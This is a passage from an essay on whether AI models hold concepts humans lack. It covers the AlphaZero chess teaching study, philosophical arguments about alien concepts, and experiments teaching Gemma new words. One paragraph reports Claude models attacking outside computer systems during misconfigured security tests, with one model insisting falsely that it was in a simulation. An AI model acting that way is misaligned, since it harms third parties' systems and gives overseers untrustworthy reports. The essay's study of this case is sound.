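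The novelty score measures what comes up in games rather than what players know, so a familiar idea could look new if it is rarely used. For example, club players know that a pawn reaching the far side of the board can become a knight instead of a queen, but they seldom have a reason to choose the knight.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The human test involved four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each studied three or four concepts, with different concepts for each player. They first tried to solve four puzzles per concept. Next, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play. They then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description of any concept, or told them which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's:

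| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 42 |
| Second | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 25 |
| Third | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 17 |
| Fourth | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 9 |

The paper gives the last improvement as 6 points, but going from 6/16 to 7/15 is a rise of 9. Altogether, the players improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%).

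The results are encouraging, but the sample is very small. Of the 13 concepts, results improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. If teaching had no effect, and each of the ten changes was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time. Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because the one calculated from the published counts is at least about 0.3. They call the study a proof of concept and say that a larger one is needed for statistical conclusions.

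The players may also have done better because they had become used to the puzzles or had learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise the second possibility, but argue that players at this level already look for ideas that aren't obvious. They assigned puzzles to the two rounds at random, which helps to balance difficulty but doesn't rule out either explanation.

The study does not describe a group of players who took both tests without the teaching. An even better comparison would have some players study AlphaZero's solutions to random positions and then take the same final test, as the researchers did with the student network. If these players improved as much as the taught players, the gains would come from general exposure to AlphaZero's play.

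### A concept or just better moves?

One of the concepts shows how hard it is to tell what the players learned. In the first puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it somewhere else, to tempt Black into pushing a pawn in front of the black king, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. White could later sacrifice the queen and get the better position, but the same sacrifice would lose if Black had not pushed the pawn.

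In the second puzzle, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that prepared a pawn sacrifice near its own king, which players usually avoid. The grandmaster called the queen move "useful" but said the later pawn advance was "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before being taught the concept and two of four afterwards.

Chess players already know about provoking a weakness and about giving up material for a long-term advantage. Schut and colleagues think the novelty is in how AlphaZero combines such ideas and when it applies them. They suggest the concept involves exploiting the opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own position, but say it isn't clear what the two puzzles have in common. So the vector may stand for one concept, or for several plans that AlphaZero happens to represent in similar directions.

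The puzzles tested whether the players could find good moves, but not whether they could recognise positions that call for the same concept. Researchers could test this by mixing positions from several concepts and asking the players which ones belong together. They could also include similar-looking positions in which the obvious move is best, to distinguish players who had acquired the concept from those who had merely learned to prefer surprising moves.

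Other researchers can examine the published puzzles but can't repeat the search for concepts, because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary. The chess studies also aren't independent of the argument for new words, since Kim co-wrote both studies, as well as the position paper with Hewitt.

Even so, the chess study is the best evidence that people can learn something from M−H. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023 preprint) describes the knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp". If the players did acquire new concepts, these were unfamiliar rather than alien, and the players learned them from examples before anyone had a word for them, though a name might help them discuss the concepts later.

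### What people could do with the knowledge

A grandmaster who learns a new plan can use it in the next game. The faint texture that makes a classifier label an image as a frog has a much less obvious use, since people already recognise frogs without it and would need a computer to detect it. A word for the texture would mainly help those who have to predict or correct the classifier.

Medicine could be an exception. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) argues that such features are common in medical images too. If one of them predicted a disease that radiologists can't see on a scan, doctors would have good reason to study it. They would first need to check that it wasn't an artefact of a particular scanner or training method.

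People can have a concept of a pattern without being able to see it. They can't see ultraviolet light, but they have a concept of it because instruments detect it and physics explains what it does. Nobody yet has a comparable explanation of the texture that makes a model label a picture of a dog as a frog.

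## Whether a concept could be beyond human expression

Whatever the four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero was at most unfamiliar, since they were able to learn it. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi worry about "alien concepts", which they define as machine concepts that matter to a model's computation but that humans fundamentally cannot comprehend. They write that if models have many important alien concepts, the whole project of interpretability may be flawed.

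They also describe these concepts as untranslatable, which isn't quite the same as incomprehensible. You can probably grasp what a friend's voice sounds like well enough to recognise it on the phone, but you couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to pick it out. Conversely, a printout of every number in a language model expresses exactly what the model computes, in symbols that people invented, but nobody can grasp it. A strictly alien concept would have to be one that people could neither grasp nor express.

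### Explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose two versions of a principle that would rule out most or all of these concepts. The strong principle of explanatory optimism is that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence, provided that its knowledge falls within some "explanatory complexity class". The weak principle is that humans can understand most of the important behaviour. The strong version allows people good explanations, memory aids, other tools and as much time as they need, so it could still be true even if nobody can keep a thousand facts in mind at once.

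Both principles are conjectures, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they offer no arguments for them. They also leave others to define an explanatory complexity class. Until someone does, the strong principle is hard to test, because its defenders could put any incomprehensible model in a higher class.

The idea comes partly from the physicist David Deutsch and is modelled on the universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can simulate any other computer. Perhaps some intelligences are similarly universal, and can understand anything that another intelligence of their class understands.

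This analogy is weak because simulating something doesn't require understanding it. With enough paper and time, you could do all of a language model's calculations by hand. You would get the right next token but might still have no idea why it was right. So the universality of computers is little reason to expect explanations to be universal too.

The weak principle depends on what "most" means. One measure Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention is the share of variation in a model's behaviour that people can explain. Suppose people understood the concepts behind 99% of the variation in a model's answers, but the other 1% determined whether it told users about its mistakes. The weak principle would be true of this model, but its users would still have reason to worry. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that a convincing case against even the weak principle should make researchers consider working on something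 else. That seems right, but researchers don't need a proof of the principle to continue, because they can find out whether they understand one concept without knowing whether they could understand them all.

### Could we recognise a thought we couldn't translate?

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in a 1974 essay, *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, that we could never have good reason to think a language was completely untranslatable. To treat a creature's noises as speech, we have to assume that some of them are about something. If every attempt to work out what they are about fails, we have no good reason to call them a language.

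Davidson thought that partial failure of translation was no better than complete failure as evidence of different concepts. He argued that we can only interpret people by assuming that they are right about most things, by our own standards. Suppose a visitor points at a cow and says "horse". She may have mistaken the animal, or she may use the word for a different group of animals than we do. On Davidson's view, there is no sharp line between having different beliefs and having different concepts, so we can't point to a clear case of different concepts.

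Cappelen and Dever, in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, think that AI systems could have contents, or meanings, that our language lacks. They imagine a community where people have started to die younger. An AI system searches medical records, weather reports, court rulings, traffic data and social media, and finds one crucial factor, which is present in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor may turn out to be a parasite, or it could be something that no word or phrase of ours picks out.

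Even then, we would know that the system was putting things into a category, and we might learn the category from examples. The concept would be unfamiliar but not strictly alien. Their second, more extreme case is a map-making system that can redesign its own methods. It gradually mixes distance, time and politics in a single layout, using symbols that have meaning only in relation to one another. Cappelen and Dever wouldn't be surprised if people eventually couldn't read these maps at all.

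One reply to Davidson's view that translation must always succeed is that we could see that a system was sorting objects intelligently and still find that none of our categories sorted them the same way. Another is that the method of interpretation assumes that the speaker has beliefs and desires, or acts rationally, or knows things, and none of these may be true of an AI system.

The second reply creates a problem, because a system without beliefs or desires may not mean anything either. Cappelen and Dever discuss a man who claims his pet rock is saying that it's snowing. When a friend objects that rocks have no thoughts or intentions, the man answers that rocks get their meanings differently, from the position of their quartz crystals. His answer is unconvincing because nothing about the crystals could make them mean snow. Similarly, anyone who claims that a machine's states have alien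 contents has to explain why those states have contents at all.

Researchers can have evidence of a representation before anyone can translate it. They can show that a pattern in the activations tracks something in the input and that later computation uses it. They can change an activation and see what happens, whereas Davidson's interpreter has only a speaker's behaviour and surroundings to go on.

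Part of Davidson's worry remains, though, because researchers would still need a way to tell whether a pattern tracks a regularity they can't describe. They could, for example, train a second network to predict, from the text alone, when the pattern will appear. If it succeeded on texts unlike its training texts, there would be a regularity to learn, even if nobody could describe it.

### Strange words and strange grammar

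"Alien" means something different again in the work of Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*. He separates three ways in which the contents that Cappelen and Dever describe might be foreign to us:

- The language has predicates as odd as Goodman's "grue". We might be unable to learn them in practice, but they do the same job as "green".
- Its sentences are made of parts that are neither names nor predicates, nor anything else found in human languages.
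- It has no sentences that are true or false. It describes things in some way that doesn't involve truth.

Eklund doesn't call a language alien if only its predicates are odd, because its structure is the same as ours. He is interested in the other two possibilities. Even a language that looks very odd may not qualify if it is built from something familiar, such as verbs. In IAI's *The metaphysics of talking to aliens*, he mentions a verb-based language invented by Jorge Luis Borges, in which the moon's rising over a river becomes "upward behind the onstreaming it mooned".

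A language could allow sentences made of two names, such as "Socrates Plato". This breaks the rules of English grammar, but if by convention such a sentence means that the two are the same person, it can be translated as "Socrates is Plato". Conversely, a machine's sentences could look like ordinary English but have a different underlying structure of meaning.

Eklund believes that alien languages are possible, mainly because he sees no good reason why they shouldn't be, and he rejects the particular arguments against them that he has considered. This is a fair reason to keep an open mind, but it doesn't make it likely that any existing machine has such a language. He tentatively connects the idea to AI through a view associated with Noam Chomsky, that people learn to speak with the help of inborn structures specific to language. Deep learning uses general methods instead, so Eklund sees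 no reason to assume that a language such a system might develop on its own would be structured like ours. He also accepts that such a system could learn human languages with their actual structure, and he calls his more speculative suggestions unclear.

The odd predicates that Eklund sets aside may matter most for interpretability. A feature is more or less active on a given text, so it works much like a predicate such as "is about coffee". If researchers find a feature that they can't describe, they will know that it sorts texts but will struggle to say how. A concept can therefore be hopelessly difficult for people without being alien in Eklund's sense.

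### A word for whatever the machine means

If every attempt to describe a feature fails, we could invent a word for whatever it represents. Cappelen and Dever suggest "gloobish", which we could start using right away if we defined it as having the property that a certain AI system picks out when its red light flashes.

Cappelen and Dever think this way of defining "gloobish" is too easy. By the same method, someone who knows no Greek could define "iliadic" as whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean. She could then use the word in a sentence, but she would be no better off than if she had quoted the Greek. They would prefer "gloobish" to mean the property itself, with the machine only determining which property that is. People often rely on each other in this way. If you can't tell a spleen from a kidney, you can still ask a doctor about your spleen, and your word refers to the right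 organ because you defer to people who know. Cappelen and Dever aren't sure that we can defer to a machine, since deferring to someone may require thinking that they know more than we do, and a machine may not *know* anything.

Richardson (2026), in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, is more confident, concluding that human languages can represent anything that any language can. The argument relies on what Richardson calls piggybacking. If we overheard angels using the word "flurg", we could decide that our new word F will refer to whatever "flurg" refers to, if it refers to anything.

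Eklund had already considered this move and objected that F wouldn't represent the thing in the same way as "flurg" does. Suppose that the single letter "A" meant the same as "Socrates is wise". The sentence has one part for Socrates and another for being wise, and the letter seems to hide this structure. Richardson replies that it needn't. We could let the crossbar of the "A" stand for Socrates and the upside-down V for being wise, and treat joining them as saying that Socrates is wise. What matters is that there is a map h between the two sets of symbols that preserves how they combine:

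h(a ∗ b) = h(a) ∘ h(b)

Here ∗ joins the strokes of the letter and ∘ joins the words of the sentence. Joining the strokes and then translating gives the same result as translating each stroke and then joining the words. Richardson argues that we could set up F to match "flurg" in a similar way.

This stipulation works for the letter "A" because we already understand the English sentence, but for "flurg" we would have to match parts that nobody has identified. Richardson accepts that such a stipulation may be hard or impossible to carry out in practice, and claims only that nothing rules it out in principle. That may be enough to answer Eklund, but it doesn't much help someone trying to understand an unexplained feature.

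Richardson also denies that piggybacking gives us everything the angels have. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding a sentence takes knowing or perceiving that it means a certain thing (the indirect view), or whether hearing it has to make you think or believe that thing yourself (the direct view). We might understand the angels indirectly, by knowing roughly what each word stands for, and still be unable to think what they think. Richardson therefore proposes that a language is alien if understanding it directly requires mental resources that people don't use to understand human languages, or requires using the ones they do use in a fundamentally different way.

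So a new word can let us refer to a property, and possibly understand it in a thin way, without giving us the concept. To test whether a researcher who uses the word "gloobish" has the concept, we could give her ten new texts. If she has to run each one through the model to find out whether it's gloobish, she can refer to the property but doesn't understand it. If she can sort the texts correctly by herself, she has at least some grasp of the concept, even if she can't define it. The grandmasters were in roughly the opposite position to a researcher who needs the model, since they may have had some grasp of a concept but had no word for it.

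The condition "if it refers to anything" also matters, because there may be no single property for the word to name if a feature exists in only one autoencoder or responds to several unrelated things.

### Finding mostly what we can name

Pierucci and colleagues use the term "xeno-representations" for distinctions that a model represents and uses but for which people have no adequate concept. They think researchers could easily have missed such representations. Probes, TCAV and Network Dissection all start from concepts that people can already name, so those are the concepts they find.

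They compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we have seen no sign of extraterrestrials in such a large universe. Networks can represent information in an enormous number of ways, but nearly all the representations researchers report look familiar, perhaps because they have searched only one part of that range.

This effect could be strong. Suppose a model has 1,000 representations, people could name 600 of them, and a search finds half of those but only 1% of the rest. It will find 300 that people can name and four that they can't, so about 99% of what it finds will be nameable, compared with 60% of all the model's representations. If people could name 950 of the 1,000, the same search would find about 475 that they could name and perhaps one that they couldn't. The results would look much the same, although the first model has 400 representations that people couldn't name and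 the second has only 50.

A search biased toward familiar concepts could produce a long list of familiar findings whether or not models contain anything else. Such a list is therefore not good evidence that familiar concepts are all they contain, though the bias doesn't show that there is more to find.

The argument also applies less directly to methods that don't start from labels, such as autoencoders. Pierucci and colleagues reply that researchers still tend to judge the results by whether people can label them. That moves the bias to a later stage, where it's easier to correct. Researchers could report how many features they failed to label and test whether those features affect the model's output as much as the labelled ones.

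### More properties than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that a model has more possible internal distinctions than people could ever describe. In this argument, Z is the set of a network's possible internal states. A property is any subset of Z, made up of the states that have the property. A description is a finite string of symbols, whether in English, mathematics or computer code.

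We can put all finite strings in one endless list, with the shortest first and strings of equal length in alphabetical order. A set whose members can be listed like this is countable. There are therefore at most countably many properties that anyone could describe. If Z is infinite, however, no list can include all of its properties. To see why, suppose that someone claims to have such a list. It might begin like this:

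| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property 1 | yes | no | yes |
| Property 2 | no | no | yes |
| Property 3 | yes | yes | yes |

The answers on the diagonal are yes, no, yes. Reversing them gives a new property with the answers no, yes, no. It differs from property 1 on state 1, from property 2 on state 2, and from property 3 on state 3. Continuing this way through the whole list gives a property that differs from every property on it. So any list of properties, including the list of those that people can describe, leaves some out.

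The proof is correct and goes back to Georg Cantor in the nineteenth century, but it doesn't use any fact about neural networks. The same reasoning applies to a pencil on a desk. If we treat space as continuous, the pencil's possible positions form an infinite set, so there are properties of its position that nobody can describe. The proof therefore doesn't show that neural networks have alien concepts.

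Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so they have a finite number of states, and a finite description can specify any property of those states. Pierucci and colleagues accept this and say that the problem then becomes the length of the description. For example, a network with ten units, each either on or off, has 2^10 = 1,024 states and 2^1,024 possible properties, which is about 1.8 × 10^308. Writing "yes" or "no" for each state describes any of these properties completely. But there are so few short strings that fewer than one property in 500,000 can have its own code that is at least 20 answers shorter than the full list.

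For ten units, the full list has only 1,024 entries. For 300 units, it would have about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. So quite small networks can have properties that nobody could write down.

The question is whether any network *uses* such a property. Suppose the ten-unit network detects something by multiplying each unit by a weight and checking whether the sum is above a cut-off. A standard counting result shows that it could detect fewer than 10^24 different properties this way, which is less than one in 10^284 of the possible properties. Each can be described briefly by ten weights and a cut-off. More layers would allow more properties, but a trained network is a finite list of numbers, so whatever it computes can be specified by giving that list and the rule for using it.

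Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that most possible properties are not representations, and that what a trained model uses is an empirical question. A more basic problem is that any representation researchers can locate has a finite description, so it can't be one of the properties that the proof shows to be missing. One of the paper's own examples of a finite description is "states in which the refusal direction exceeds threshold t". That description only designates some states, and it would work just as well for a direction that nobody could interpret. The proof separates properties that people can specify from those they can't, but any xeno-representation that researchers could find would have to be among the properties that people can specify but don't understand.

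### Looking for one

This is why designation matters so much to Pierucci and colleagues. They want researchers to locate a structure and study its effects first, and to ask what it means only afterwards. Biologists have done something similar with sperm whales, whose calls they can describe in terms of rhythm, tempo and ornamentation, although much of what the calls are for is still unknown. A candidate for a xeno-representation should meet three criteria:

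- Researchers can find the same structure repeatedly across a defined set of contexts.
- Changing it affects the model's computation or behaviour.
- The available ways of interpreting it give weak or unstable answers, while the structure itself stays the same.

For the second criterion, they compare the probability of some outcome Y with and without an intervention. If Z_ξ is the internal variable for a candidate ξ, the test is whether

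P(Y | do(Z_ξ = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z_ξ = z)),

where "do" means that researchers set the variable themselves instead of waiting for it to take that value. Adding almost anything to an activation can disrupt a model, so they recommend comparing the result with the effect of random directions of matching size. They would also choose the candidate and the outcome on one set of data and test them on another. Otherwise, someone who tried thousands of features and outcomes would be sure to find a striking pair by luck.

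Y can be an unfamiliar kind of behaviour. In one of their examples, the candidate makes it more likely that the first and fifteenth words of a text both contain the letter "a". It would be bizarre for a model to represent this, but it can be described in one sentence, and they agree that people could understand a case like this completely.

A harder example is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a musical cadence that resolves unexpectedly, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch that changes a program's result. People would probably label it "violated expectations". Pierucci and colleagues suggest that the model could be tracking something more precise that this label only approximates. To show that, researchers would need cases where expectations are violated but the feature doesn't activate, or where it activates although no expectation is violated.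 Those cases would also be the most useful ones for improving the label.

These examples are all hypothetical, and Pierucci and colleagues report no confirmed xeno-representation. They do discuss a real case, investigated by Anthropic, in which Claude models attacked outside computer systems during misconfigured security tests. One model kept stating that it was in a simulation despite substantial evidence that it wasn't. Pierucci and colleagues use the case to show that a model's stated reasons can differ from what drives its actions, and they warn against taking it as evidence of a xeno-representation.

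The third criterion would also admit some candidates that are merely difficult. A component of the modular addition network could have met all three criteria until Nanda, Chan and colleagues thought of describing it in terms of waves. However many descriptions fail, a later one might succeed and remove the candidate from the list. Pierucci and colleagues allow for this, and hope that some candidates will move from designation to partial translation and eventually to understanding.

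It's also unclear what would be left to understand once researchers knew enough about a candidate. Pierucci and colleagues imagine knowing which inputs activate a representation, which other representations are close to it and what happens when it is turned up or down, but still having no compact way to say what it represents. But Freiesleben's conditions for a human label also concern when a part of the network is active and what it does. If people could state both in general terms, they would have an interpretation, though perhaps a long one. With only a list of past cases, they wouldn't know what the representation would do next. A concept would be strictly alien only if people could never get beyond such a list, however long they studied it.

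Pierucci and colleagues think groups of AI agents trained to cooperate may be a likely source of such concepts, because the agents are rewarded for being understood by one another and not by people. They cite experiments in which agents developed signals that worked almost perfectly but that people found hard to interpret. In another experiment, agents that began with human language drifted away from it when trained only on success at a task. However, an unreadable code can still carry ordinary messages, as military ciphers do. Researchers would find an alien concept there only if they cracked the code and still could not say what the agents were talking about.

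## Teaching a model a new word and asking what it means

Unlike a sperm whale, a language model can answer questions in English, so researchers can teach it a new word and then ask what the word means. In their position paper, Hewitt and colleagues tried out a method for teaching new words, called neologism learning. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method more thoroughly in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* and also asked the model to define the words.

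### How the model learns the word

Suppose researchers want a word for very short answers, and call it "brell". The spelling only matters to people, because the model sees nothing but the word's embedding. The training has four steps:

1. Add "brell" to the model's vocabulary as a single token, and start it off with a copy of the embedding of some unrelated word, such as "accurate".
2. Freeze the rest of the model, so that training can't change any other number in it.
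3. Collect questions and add "Give me a brell answer" to each one. Pair each question with a preferred answer, which is short, and a rejected answer, which is what the model would normally write.
4. Adjust the embedding of "brell" little by little to make the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

In symbols, training looks for the embedding E_w that minimises the average of

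L(x, y_c, y_r)

over all the examples, where x is the question with the new word in it, y_c is the preferred ("chosen") answer, y_r is the rejected one, and L is a penalty.

To define the penalty, let r(y) = log[p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)], where p is the probability that the model now gives to answer y and p₀ is the probability it gave before training. A positive r(y) means that the answer has become more likely. The penalty is then

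L = −log σ(β[r(y_c) − r(y_r)]) − log σ(βr(y_c)).

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the penalty reacts to changes. (The formula in the 2025 study has a plus sign where the usual version of the first term has a minus. This is the usual version.) The first term rewards a growing gap between the two answers. The second rewards making the preferred answer more likely than it was. With β = 1:

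- Before training, both values of r are 0, and the penalty is 0.69 + 0.69 = 1.39.
- If r rises to 2 for the preferred answer and falls to −1 for the rejected one, the penalty is 0.05 + 0.13 = 0.18.
- If r falls to −1 for the preferred answer and to −4 for the rejected one, the penalty is 0.05 + 1.31 = 1.36.

The gap is 3 in both of the last two cases, so the first term is the same for both. Without the second term, training could succeed by making good answers rarer, as long as bad answers became even rarer.

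Soft prompting, an older method, also trains embeddings for a frozen model, but it puts them in front of every input. People choose when to use a neologism and what to say around it.

### Three early trials

The position paper describes three small trials on a Gemma model from Google. In the first, Hewitt and colleagues prompted Gemma to "ensure" that its response was between 400 and 600 words long, or between 600 and 1,000. Gemma never did so on the test questions. They then replaced "ensure" with a new word and trained the word on answers of the right length, and many more responses fell within the range. The prompt still gave the range in ordinary numbers, so the new word meant something like "ensure, and really do it".

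In the second trial, the researchers taught Gemma a word for variety. Gemma had to repeatedly guess a secret whole number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the number within ten tries 69% of the time, since 1 − (8/9)^10 = 0.69. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 tries gave it only about a 20% chance. The researchers trained the new word on responses that a stronger model had written to differ from its earlier ones. When the prompt included this word, Gemma varied its guesses much more and was far more likely to find the number.

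Only the third trial was meant to convey a concept from the machine to people. Gemma wrote several responses to each instruction and scored them itself. The researchers used the highest-scoring response as the preferred example and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one, so the new word stood for whatever Gemma scores as good. Gemma's average score was 3.8 out of 5 when they asked for "extremely" good responses in this sense, and 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not" good ones.

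The difference is in the right direction, and the training examples never included "not". Gemma gives most responses a 4, which leaves little room for a large difference. But it's unclear how much anyone learned about Gemma's idea of quality. Asked for an "extremely not" good tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused and warned about hazardous ingredients, which fits its habit of giving refusals low scores. The researchers could see that habit in the scores without a new word. A comparison with plain "extremely good" would also help, since the new word is only useful if it captures something that "good" misses.

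### Seven concepts and a score

For the larger study, Hewitt and colleagues taught Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model, a separate word for each of seven concepts. A stronger model wrote the preferred answers by following an English instruction such as "Be as concise as possible." The researchers trained each word on 700 questions, with three answers per question, and tested it on 100 others.

They measured how much of the gap between Gemma's normal answers and the training answers each word closed:

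gap closed = (score with the word − normal score) / (training score − normal score)

Gemma's normal answers average 42.9 sentences, for example, and the training answers for "single sentence" average 1.2. A word that brought the average down to 10 would close 32.9/41.7, or 79%, of the gap. A score above 100% means that the answers went further than the training data. The last three columns show how well Gemma's own descriptions of each word worked in its place:

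| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

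The new words controlled the model very well, except for long answers. The choice of penalty mattered, because training only to make the preferred answers more likely closed 70% of the gap on average. Showing Gemma ten examples in the prompt instead of training a word also did much worse, closing 46% of the gap on the five concepts the researchers tried this way. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, closed 86% from examples alone, so a trained word may help small models most.

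A word should also work in sentences that the learner hasn't seen before, and at first these words only partly did. On the five concepts tested this way, they closed about 100% of the gap in the sentence used for training, but an average of 75% across a few similar sentences and 52% when a prompt asked for two concepts at once. Training on a wider range of sentences, including some with "not", raised the last two figures to 96% and 76%. So the embedding can behave like a word, but it needs varied training examples.

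The researchers also tried five concepts from AxBench, a set of tests for steering language models, including references to islands, forms of the word "write", and payments and salaries. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how fluent it was and how well it followed the instruction, and combined the three scores. The new words, each a single token, did about as well as full English descriptions of the concepts, with responses averaging 1.79 and 1.82 respectively.

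### Combining three words

One experiment involved a concept that's harder to recognise. Hewitt and colleagues trained three words together: one for short answers, one for answers with more numbers, and one for "likely" answers, which Gemini rates as more probable than a reference answer. They compared the words with few-shot prompting, using five examples in the prompt.

For "likely" alone, the new word succeeded on 67% of questions and few-shot prompting on 28%. Few-shot prompting did better for short answers, with 92% against 74%. When the prompt asked for all three at once, the results were:

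| | Short | More numbers | Likely | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 39% | 47% | 67% | 0.48 |
| Few-shot prompting | 40% | 87% | 24% | 0.39 |

The overall score is the harmonic mean, 3/(1/a + 1/b + 1/c), which a single low value pulls down sharply. The ordinary averages are almost the same, at 0.51 for the new words and 0.50 for few-shot prompting. The new words' scores are therefore more balanced, mainly because the new words can convey "likely", which five examples can't do.

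"Likely" is the closest thing in the study to a machine's concept. A person can understand the definition but couldn't reliably tell which of two answers Gemini would give a higher probability. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the model learned part of the concept from short answers that also happened to be likely. Asking the model to describe this word would have been a good test of whether people could learn something from it, but they report descriptions only for the seven simpler concepts.

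### Asking for a definition

Hewitt and colleagues use the term self-verbalization for a model's own description of a word it has learned. They were surprised that this worked, because the training data contained only examples of the behaviour, not descriptions of it. The word for wrong answers started from the embedding of "single", yet Gemma described such answers as "like a digital shrug, a refusal to engage fully with the question".

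A fluent definition may still be false. Plug-in evaluation tests the model's definition by putting it in the prompt in place of the new word and measuring whether it changes the answers in the same way as the word did. If Gemma says that "brell" means "brief", the test is to ask for "a brief answer" and count the words.

The idea came from an experiment in which the researchers trained a new word on single-sentence answers and asked Gemma for ten synonyms. Gemma made up an Ancient Greek origin for the word, claimed it meant "not" or "without", and offered synonyms including "no", "lack", "absence" and "void". Adding "Give me a lack answer" to questions cut the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, even though "lack" had looked like a mistake. When asked for a tiramisu recipe this way, Gemma listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers, and added "Repeat." The same request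 cut the median length of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers from 37 sentences to 4, although that model had never seen the new word.

Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that to people seems unrelated to the new word but has the same effect on a model. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt adds that "lack" describes the new word better than "single-sentence" does, because asking Gemma for a single-sentence answer doesn't produce the same terse tone.

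The result for "lack" is less striking next to those for other words. "Lack" closes 65% of the gap in sentence count, while "statement", another of Gemma's synonyms, closes 86%, and even "text" closes 60%. "Record" has no effect, so not every odd noun before "answer" makes Gemma brief, but a fair test would compare "lack" with a large set of random words. Gemma and Gemini are both Google models, so their agreement is weak evidence about models in general. To show that a synonym is machine-only, researchers would also have to try it on people, since someone asked for "a lack answer" might leave things out too.

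### Leftovers from the starting word

Some of the other strange synonyms may simply be synonyms for the existing words that the new words started as copies of. The word for short answers began as a copy of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate", "identical" and "corresponding". The word for using "like" began as a copy of "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". These synonyms had almost no effect on how often Gemma used "like".

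If so, Gemma's descriptions partly reflected the embedding's starting point instead of what training had added. This wouldn't explain every case, because the word for long answers also started from "accurate", yet Gemma sensibly described it as "detailed", "extensive" and "lengthy". Researchers could check by training each word several times from different starting points. Synonyms that kept coming up would be more likely to reflect the concept.

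### When a bad description gets a good score

To get longer descriptions, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma twelve questions about each word and had Gemini 2.5 Flash turn the replies into a single instruction. These instructions closed 83% of the gap on average, much better than the synonyms did. But the instruction for wrong answers shows that a description can score well and still be inaccurate.

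The training data for that word was answers with factual errors or other serious flaws. Gemma's replies about it were inconsistent. In one it mentioned misspellings and abbreviations, in another it promised to be "friendly and helpful", and in a third it proposed answering every question with a random word such as "banana" or "bicycle". Gemini's summary was an instruction to reply with a random word or string of characters and avoid complete sentences. This closed 127% of the gap, because a string of random characters is certainly a wrong answer. But someone who read this description would expect gibberish and could believe a fluent answer with a false date.

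Plug-in evaluation therefore checks only the property that researchers measure. As a second test, researchers could give people the description and some new answers, and ask them which answers the model wrote in response to the new word.

Gemini's skill at spotting patterns may also partly explain the long descriptions. When Gemma answered questions about its word for using "like", its replies were full of "like", and Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini picked up this pattern from the replies. If so, Gemini was labelling Gemma's behaviour from the outside, as people do when they label a feature from examples. That can produce a good description, but it isn't evidence that Gemma can report what the word means to it.

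### Prompts that read as something else

Instead of questioning the model, researchers could look for the ordinary words whose embeddings are closest to the trained one. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that this can go badly wrong. They trained prompts for GPT-2 Large on five classification tasks, such as telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. Each prompt was a sequence of embeddings, which they read by replacing each embedding with the word that had the highest dot product with it.

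This reading throws away a lot of information. Suppose "cat" has the embedding (1, 0) and "dog" has (0, 1). Then (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.5) both read as "cat", although a model may treat them very differently.

Khashabi and colleagues exploited this by training each prompt both to do its task and to stay close to the embeddings of a text they had chosen. They used 62 texts, some of them instructions for different tasks and others random sentences. On average, the prompts lost less than about 2% of their accuracy while sharing around 94% of their words with the chosen text. A prompt that sorted film reviews could read as an instruction for a different task.

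They built these prompts to be misleading, so the result doesn't show how often an ordinary trained word would mislead anyone. Building them was also much harder with only four tokens, and a neologism has just one. Asking the model for a definition is also a different method from looking up the nearest words, and may be more reliable. Still, the experiment shows that a trained prompt can work very well even when its nearest words give no indication of what it does, which is a good reason to test every description.

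### Concepts that people had already chosen

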